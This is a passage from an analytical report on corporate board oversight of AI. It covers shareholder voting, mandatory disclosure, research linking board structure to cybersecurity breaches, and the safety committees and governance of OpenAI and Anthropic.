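Shareholders who dislike a company's approach to AI can vote against its directors or support another shareholder's proposal. Many large investors take voting advice from ISS or Glass Lewis, the two main proxy advisers. Glass Lewis added a section on AI to its US policy for 2025. It generally makes no recommendation based on AI oversight alone, but it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. ISS has relied on its general policy of opposing directors after serious failures of risk oversight. Under either policy, the adviser is unlikely to oppose directors over an AI failure that harms only people outside the company.

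Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British asset manager Legal & General have published expectations that boards take responsibility for AI and that companies explain how they manage its risks. But Tonello (2026) reports in *2026 Proxy Season Review* that major asset managers now give more weight to financial materiality and less to prescriptive demands. Proxy advisers have also lost influence, and one of them, Glass Lewis, plans to stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027.

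Shareholders filed 24 proposals about AI in the first half of 2026, up from 18 in 2025. Fifteen went to a vote, and none passed.

| Subject of the proposal | Average support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's use of water and energy, climate commitments, data practices | 10% to 22% |
| New oversight structures or broad responsible-AI governance | 0% to 4% |

Some proposals once got more support. In 2024, about 38% of votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix backed requests for a report on AI.

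Support for oversight proposals is low even though the investors MSCI consulted widely agreed that boards' AI oversight is largely symbolic. They may doubt that a new committee would fix the problem, and may prefer to raise it with directors in private. The voting figures also understate support at some technology companies. At Meta and Alphabet, for example, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, so a proposal can fail by a wide margin even if many other shareholders support it.

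Such proposals may soon be rarer. A company can already leave out a proposal that won less than 5% of the vote last time, if shareholders have voted on it only once in the past five years. The September plan would abolish the rule that requires companies to publish these proposals at all. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds its authority and that the matter belongs to the states. No state currently requires companies to publish these proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Investors could still vote against directors, but directors in the Russell 3000 won an average of 95% of votes in 2026.

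### Should the law require disclosure?

The best argument for mandatory reporting is that it would let investors compare companies. If every bank reported how many high-risk AI systems it had and what share it had tested in the past year, an investor could ask the bank with the lowest share to explain. Voluntary reports seldom allow such comparisons. Saeri and colleagues describe an international scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, in which 24 organizations filed reports in the first round. Reviewers found the reports too general to compare or verify. The organizers revised the questions in May 2026, but a company can still complete the form without naming any AI risk it faces.

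A disclosure rule may also change what companies do. In 2013 Britain began requiring listed companies to publish their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to a 2021 study by Benedikt Downar and four colleagues, which the MIT researchers cite. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected all of Europe, such as a recession, though something else specific to Britain could have contributed.

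AI might not follow the same pattern. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company, and the factories in the study already had to measure their emissions under European rules. AI has no such unit, and each bank defines its own incidents, so companies might report fewer incidents by changing their definitions rather than improving their systems. The United States is also moving away from the climate model. In May, the SEC proposed withdrawing its climate rules in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

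Opponents of mandatory disclosure expect it to produce the same stock phrases that the banking associations complain about in cyber reports, because lawyers prefer wording that has already held up in a lawsuit. They also object to the cost. A large bank already has people who could gather the figures, but a company with 300 employees might have to hire someone, even if its AI wasn't risky.

The most serious drawback of a disclosure rule is that it can reward companies for not testing their AI. Suppose one bank tests its loan model by district and reports that the model wrongly refuses 20% of rural applicants, while another never runs the test and reports no known problems. The first bank gets bad headlines and perhaps a lawsuit, and its lawyers may advise it to test less next year. Requiring companies to disclose what they have tested as well as what they have found could reduce this incentive.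 The second bank would then have to write "not tested", though it could still avoid that by running an easy test.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, with more added for vulnerable sectors and for particular roles, such as deployer. That would cost less than requiring every company to report on all 24 risks. A short rule seems worth trying for large companies, provided it requires checkable facts, such as dates, numbers of systems and the names of committees. The evidence from emissions reporting is encouraging, but emissions are much easier to measure than AI risks.

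### An empty disclosure and a useful one

A board does not have to wait for a rule. Both columns below are invented extracts from the bank's annual report.

| Subject | Empty | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Use | "We leverage AI across our business to enhance the customer experience." | "A model bought from an outside supplier scores 70% of our consumer loan applications. Loan officers review its refusals." |
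| Harm | "AI may produce inaccurate or biased results, which could harm our reputation." | "In 2026 the model wrongly refused about 740 applicants in one district because income data were out of date. We have invited them all to reapply." |
| Testing | "We are committed to responsible AI and robust testing." | "We have eight high-risk systems. Suppliers changed three of them last quarter, and we had retested one by year-end." |
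| Oversight | "Our board recognizes the importance of AI governance." | "The risk committee discussed AI at all six of its meetings. It must approve any restart after a serious incident." |

The statements in the empty column are all true, but a supermarket chain could print them unchanged. Directors reviewing a draft can quickly test each sentence by asking whether another company could publish it as written. If so, investors will learn almost nothing from it.

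The useful column would make the bank's lawyers nervous because it discloses an error and an overdue test, both of which a plaintiff could quote. The bank could leave out details that would help a fraudster, such as the cut-off score, without making the rest less informative. It might also decide that the 740 refusals are immaterial and omit them, which the law would probably allow. In that case, the board should at least make sure the bank has contacted the 740 applicants, because they won't find out from its annual report.

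## Whether board oversight changes what companies do

Investors can't tell from a bank's description of its AI oversight, even a full and honest one, whether that oversight makes the bank's AI safer. Its loan model could still be rejecting qualified applicants. Few researchers have studied whether board oversight makes AI safer. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where researchers have spent about a decade comparing companies' boards with their records of data breaches.

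### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

If the bank's board sets up an AI committee, the board's structure changes. Mentioning the committee in the annual report changes the bank's disclosure. If the committee gets staff to retest the loan model after every supplier update, the bank's safety practice changes too. If the model then rejects fewer creditworthy applicants, the bank is doing less harm.

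A company can stop after any of these steps. Boeing's safety committee met often, but a panel still blew off one of its aircraft. Researchers therefore learn little about harm by counting committees. The outcomes are also hard to tell apart in the data, because outsiders usually learn about a board's structure from the company's disclosures.

Some of the most quoted findings don't address these outcomes. MIT's result on return on equity is about profit, and the interviews in *Inexpert Supervision* are about how directors question security chiefs.

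### Security ratings

The simplest evidence favors board committees. Diligent Institute's *Cybersecurity, audit, and the board* (2024) covers 4,149 listed companies in seven countries. Diligent sells software to boards, and its partner in the study, Bitsight, sells security ratings. Bitsight scores each company from 250 to 900 on what it can observe from outside, such as whether public servers run outdated software.

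| Board committees | Companies | Average rating | Share rated "advanced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risk, cyber or safety committee | 1,065 | 710 | 45% |
| An audit committee only | 2,888 | 710 | 41% |
| Neither | 196 | 650 | 16% |

The rating measures the part of safety practice that outsiders can see, but the researchers compared simple averages without adjusting for country, industry or size. Average ratings ranged from 630 in communications to 730 in health care, so a different mix of industries could easily produce a 60-point gap.

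Companies with a risk committee had the same average rating overall as those with only an audit committee, but they did better among both large and mid-sized companies. Among large companies, those with a risk committee averaged 690 and those with only an audit committee averaged 670. Among mid-sized companies, the averages were 730 and 720. This can happen if large companies, which have lower ratings, are also more likely to have risk committees. Differences in company size hide a small difference in ratings here, but they could just as easily create one.

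In the study, companies with a cybersecurity expert on the audit or risk committee averaged 700, while those whose expert sat on neither averaged 580. Diligent Institute concludes that putting the expert on the right committee "makes a significant difference". However, the 580 average seems to come from just two companies, which had an expert but no audit or risk committee.

### More oversight, more breaches

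Frank's doctoral dissertation, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, compared breaches at companies with and without technology committees, cybersecurity committees, and directors with backgrounds in technology, cybersecurity, consulting or the largest accounting firms. In its simplest analysis, companies with most of these features had more breaches than companies without them. The data covered 70,606 firm-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2021 and included 1,080 confirmed breaches, or about one for every 65 firm-years.

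Frank suggests that breaches lead to cybersecurity committees, rather than the reverse. After an attack, embarrassed directors set up a committee or recruit an expert, so the committee and the breach appear together in the data.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a conference paper on US public companies, finds that they add directors with IT degrees after a cyberattack. They may also react to attacks on other companies. *Widely publicized events and the demand for director skills*, a thesis, finds that companies changed their preferences for directors with IT skills after the breaches at Target and Equifax, although their own risk had not changed.

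Size can have a similar effect. Large companies attract more attackers, and they can also more easily afford another committee.

### Why better detection can look like worse security

A breach enters these databases only if someone notices it and reports it. Suppose one bank suffers ten intrusions, and detects and reports three. A second bank, whose committee paid for better monitoring, suffers six, and detects and reports five. A researcher who counts reported breaches will wrongly conclude that the second bank is less safe.

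*Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ* (Haislip, Lim and Pinsker, 2017) uses this argument to explain why companies with a technology committee reported more breaches. Its introduction describes a comparison of 265 breached companies with 265 similar companies that had no breach, which would be a good way to account for size. But the results in its tables come from a different sample, which covers 9,633 firm-years at large and mid-sized US companies from 2005 to 2013 and includes 127 breaches.

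In that sample, companies with a technology committee had nearly three times the odds of reporting a breach, after adjusting for size, debt and other factors. But only about five of the 127 breaches (3.9%) happened at companies with such a committee, so the result depends on very few cases.

Haislip and colleagues also found that companies whose chief financial officer had IT expertise reported fewer breaches. They interpret this as better prevention, and the higher number of reports at companies with technology committees as better detection. They predicted both results, and either explanation could be right. But if good governance can either raise or lower the number of reported breaches, we can't use that number to tell which companies are well governed. The researchers accept that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that companies with technology committees suffer more breaches.

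They also point out that companies with both a technology committee and an executive with IT expertise reported no breaches. The sample had at most 40 such firm-years, which would produce about half a breach at the sample's average rate, so finding none is unsurprising. Treating this as evidence that the combination prevents breaches is a mistake, just as it is a mistake to trust a chatbot because it passed a short test.

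### Comparing a company with itself

Frank tried to account for lasting differences between companies by using fixed effects. This method compares each company with itself in other years, so anything that stays the same, such as its industry, doesn't affect the comparison. With fixed effects, the result for cybersecurity committees changed sign, and companies had fewer breaches in the years when they had such a committee.

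The change suggests that the original link came largely from which companies set up committees, and not from what the committees did. The timing of breaches can produce the same result even if the committees prevented none. Suppose a company suffers a breach in 2015, sets up a committee in 2016, and has no more breaches through 2021. It has one breach in the twelve years without a committee and none in the six years with one, so its record will make the committee look effective in a fixed-effects analysis. But at the average rate in Frank's data, a company has about a 91% chance of having no breach in any six years.

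One way to reduce this problem is to leave out the year or two before each committee began and check whether the result holds. Another is to look for something that gives companies more expertise for reasons unrelated to their own breaches. *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* tries the second approach and reports that US companies with a larger share of IT-educated directors had fewer breaches from 2010 to 2021, especially breaches that exploit human error, such as phishing. When breaches happened, these companies lost fewer records and less money.

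To test whether the directors caused this, the paper uses differences between states in the supply of IT-educated directors, which changed after states passed laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. A company in a state with many such directors should be more likely to appoint one, whether or not it has just been attacked. The method works only if the laws affect breaches solely through the supply of directors. That seems unlikely, because the laws also change how many breaches companies report and give companies a reason to spend more on security.

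In *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, Li, Krause and Withers (2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. They examined chief executives who had worked in IT and boards with ties to technology firms, usually through a shared director. Both features were associated with a lower risk of a breach at larger companies, compared with smaller ones, though all Fortune 500 companies are big. Each feature seemed to work better when the other was present. Li and colleagues did not study committees, so their result neither supports nor contradicts Frank's.

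### A European law as a natural experiment

A new law can help separate cause from effect, because companies don't choose when it passes. *Across the Pond* (Klein, Manini and Shi, 2021) compares the proxy statements of 2,093 US companies before and after the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. The law also covers US companies whose websites have users in the EU.

Many things changed between 2014 and 2017, including the number of breaches in the news, so a before-and-after comparison would prove little. Klein and colleagues therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, with health-care companies as the comparison group. US law had regulated the privacy of medical records since 1996, so the GDPR should have made less difference to health-care companies. If other companies' boards changed more than health-care boards did, the extra change may be due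 to the GDPR.

| US companies whose proxy statement showed | Before | After | Larger rise outside health care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of "cyber" | 10.7% | 23.1% | Yes |
| Cyber risk assigned to the board or a committee | 8.9% | 17.3% | Yes |
| A director with cyber or IT expertise | 17.3% | 23.4% | No |

Klein and colleagues found evidence that the GDPR led boards to talk about cyber risk and assign responsibility for it, but not that it led them to recruit experts. The law may not have caused even those changes. If it had, companies that do a lot of business in Europe should have changed most, and they did not. Klein and colleagues think the law alerted boards everywhere, but something else in those years may have affected companies outside health care more than those in it. The measures also come from proxy statements, so some of the change may be in what companies wrote rather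 than in what their boards did.

In the same paper, companies whose boards had changed more between 2014 and 2016 were less likely to suffer a breach or cyberattack from 2017 to 2019, on most of the measures the researchers could test. This is some of the best evidence that oversight helps, because reverse causation is less of a worry than in the other studies. The board changes came first, and the researchers excluded companies that had suffered an attack between 2005 and 2014 and adjusted for attacks in 2015 and 2016.

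But this part of the paper compares companies whose boards changed a lot with companies whose boards changed little, without using the law. The first group may also have hired better security staff or bought better software. For example, a capable new security chief might persuade the board to take an interest in cybersecurity and also be the reason breaches fall. The paper's second measure of risk, press coverage of data security, gave mixed results. Companies that made a risk or technology committee responsible for cyber risk received less coverage, but companies that assigned it to the board or any of its committees received more.

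### What researchers have measured for AI

No published study seems to show that board oversight or directors' expertise reduces AI incidents or makes companies' AI practices safer. Most of the research from 2025 and 2026 measures companies' disclosures.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from the British market. In 2025, 41% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% gave substantive detail, such as a specific control or target. Just seven of all the reports disclosed harm from AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* concludes that this low count almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents happen. Annual reports therefore disclose too few AI harms to show whether board oversight reduces them.

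Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a report with UNESCO on almost 3,000 companies, comes closer to comparing oversight structures with what companies do. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% of the companies report that the board or a committee oversees AI, but only 31% can show they have a team or other resource for AI governance. Thomson Reuters reports that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments.

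If these figures cover the same companies, at most 28% do impact assessments. Even if all of those companies have board oversight, at least 12% of the total have board oversight but don't do impact assessments. That is nearly a third of the companies that report board oversight. The figures come from public information, though, and some companies may do assessments that they don't publish.

Other studies start from incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses 480 incidents since 2020 from a public database of AI failures to examine whether companies' duties to monitor, report and assess took effect after something went wrong. It does not examine boards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts responses to AI incidents into categories, including board structure and oversight. Two raters checked the same 300 items; they agreed that 10 belonged in that category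 and disagreed about seven others. If companies change their boards after AI incidents, future studies of AI will face the same reverse causation problem as studies of breaches.

| Study | What it records about the board | Outcome it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Diligent Institute | Committees and cyber experts | Safety practice, seen from outside |
| Haislip and colleagues | Technology committees | Harm, as reported breaches |
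| Frank | Committees and directors' backgrounds | Harm, as confirmed breaches |
| *Corporate Cybersecurity Governance* | Directors with IT degrees | Harm, as disclosed breaches and their cost |
| Li and colleagues | Ties to technology firms | Harm, as breaches |
| Klein and colleagues | Attention, expertise and assignments in proxy statements | Board structure as disclosed, then harm |
| Thomson Reuters Foundation | Board oversight, as disclosed | Structure and safety practice, as disclosed |
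| *The AI Risk Observatory* | Nothing | Disclosure |

### Boards that can stop a release

The few boards with explicit power over AI safety belong to developers of the most advanced models, so they are the best place to look for a case where a board changed what its company did.

Even there, such powers are uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many taken from aviation, nuclear power and banking. It found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% on this criterion. Anthropic, the third, scored 25% because its full board receives safety reports but has no dedicated risk committee, so a stricter count would be two. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit.

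These scores measure what developers promise in one kind of document. Microsoft, for instance, scored low on board committees although it had told shareholders that its directors oversee AI. A developer can also score high without doing much of what it promises. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious commitments because they face less pressure to carry them out.

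OpenAI has the most detailed arrangements. In 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee a committee of independent directors, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. Management briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases, and the committee and the full board can delay a release until OpenAI addresses their concerns, according to The Decoder. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the board may also reverse management's decision.

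In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the most important is that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The group's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the nonprofit can also halt the release of a model.

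On paper, OpenAI's directors have to put avoiding harm to outsiders ahead of profit. This is a big departure from ordinary company law, which gives directors little reason to consider such harm.

The committee's independence is less complete. Fortune (2025) reports that Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he can attend all of the corporation's board meetings and see the information it receives on AI safety. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the corporation's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The others may serve on both, so to halt a release they might have to overrule a decision they had already accepted as directors of the corporation.

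The committee also depends on the information it receives. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from new models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Directors have good reason to find out whether it does, because they can't halt a release over a danger that nobody has measured.

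Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asks people to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee meets in private, so its work is hard to judge that way.

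Anthropic divides oversight between its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on what each model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Trust gets the same reports and gives its views on policy changes, but Stelling and colleagues do not mention any power for it to veto a release.

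The Trust's main power is therefore to influence who sits on the board. This is a slow way to influence any one release, but it could make directors less afraid of investors. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company has since issued a third version of its safety policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which other developers had not done when they weakened their own policies.

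### What November 2023 showed

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it but gave few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

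OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, and neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. But that power is of little use if the company doesn't survive the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could quit. The directors also had trouble explaining their decision. A board with a written record of specific warnings and management's replies might have kept the support of more of the staff.

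Lawyers who reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's summary. The common view that a safety board lost to commercial interests therefore goes beyond the evidence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have stopped that release, whatever their powers, because they did not know about it in advance.

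The committee's power to delay a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive because it is less drastic. Employees are unlikely to resign over a three-week delay. A bank's board has a similar power when it decides whether a high-risk system may restart.

### Has a board ever delayed a release?

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of a board ordering a developer to delay or change an AI release. The nearest candidate is OpenAI's delay of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which the company attributed to security concerns voiced by its researchers, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI's explanation leaves open whether its Safety and Security Committee ordered the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards.

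According to Fortune, Kolter said in 2025 that the committee can request delays until OpenAI takes certain precautions, but he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. If managers know that the committee will ask about a test, they may fix any problem before the meeting, and the committee will have changed the release without voting to delay it. An idle committee that approves everything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could settle this by publishing, a year late if necessary, how many releases the committee reviewed, how many it delayed or attached conditions to, and what the conditions were. This would reveal no trade secrets and would be more informative than a description of the committee's powers.

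### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could get a much better answer if regulators introduced a rule in stages. Suppose a supervisor of 600 banks requires a board committee at each one to receive independent test results for every high-risk AI system. The supervisor draws lots to decide which 200 banks start in 2027, which in 2028 and which in 2029.

The lottery deals with reverse causation, because a bank can't join the first group just because it has had a bad year. The banks that start later show what would have happened without the rule. The invented figures below are the share of test cases that the banks' systems get wrong:

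| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 banks that start in 2027 | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| 400 banks that start later | 10% | 8% | −2 points |

Errors fell by four points in the first group, but they also fell by two points at banks where nothing had changed, perhaps because suppliers improved their models. Studying only the first group would therefore overstate the rule's effect, which is closer to two points.

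Someone other than the banks would have to measure the errors. The supervisor's testers could run the same set of past applications through every bank's system, without knowing which group each bank is in. If the banks reported their own incidents, the more diligent boards would find more of them, and the rule would seem to make things worse. The AI-incident item that Strauss and colleagues propose for Form 8-K might be useful to investors, but it would have this weakness as an outcome measure.

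Researchers also need to know how many systems each bank uses. A bank with 12 incidents and 240 systems has one incident for every 20 systems, while a bank with 6 incidents and 40 systems has about one for every seven. Counting incidents alone would make the first bank look twice as bad. The supervisor should decide what counts as a system and which systems are high-risk, since a bank could otherwise improve its figures by reclassifying its systems. If banks respond to the rule by using less AI, researchers should report that separately from any improvement in the safety of the systems they keep.

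Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of systems needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of systems that have a serious incident in a year without the rule and with it. If the rule halved that share from 2% to 1%, n would be about 2,300. At eight high-risk systems per bank, that means about 290 banks in each group, and more in practice, because systems at the same bank tend to share faults. One year of data from the first 200 banks would not be enough.

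Safety practice is easier to study because there is more of it to observe. Testers could plant errors and record the share that reviewers catch. If the rule raised that share from 60% to 70%, detecting the change would take only about 350 planted errors in each group by the same formula, though clustering would again raise the number. Researchers could have that result within a year and keep counting incidents after that.

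Supervisors rarely assign rules to companies at random, but governments sometimes stagger them by accident. Many EU governments were late to put NIS2, which gives management bodies cybersecurity duties, into national law. Researchers could compare companies in countries that passed their laws early with similar companies in countries that passed them late. They would struggle to isolate the effect of board oversight, since the same laws also require better security and more incident reporting. Researchers can't make the same comparison for the AI Act, because its duties for high-risk systems start on the same dates across the EU.

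Researchers should record board structure, disclosure, safety practice and harm separately at every company, whatever rule they study. If the rule produced new committees and longer reports but reviewers caught no more errors than before, that would be good evidence that the oversight was symbolic.
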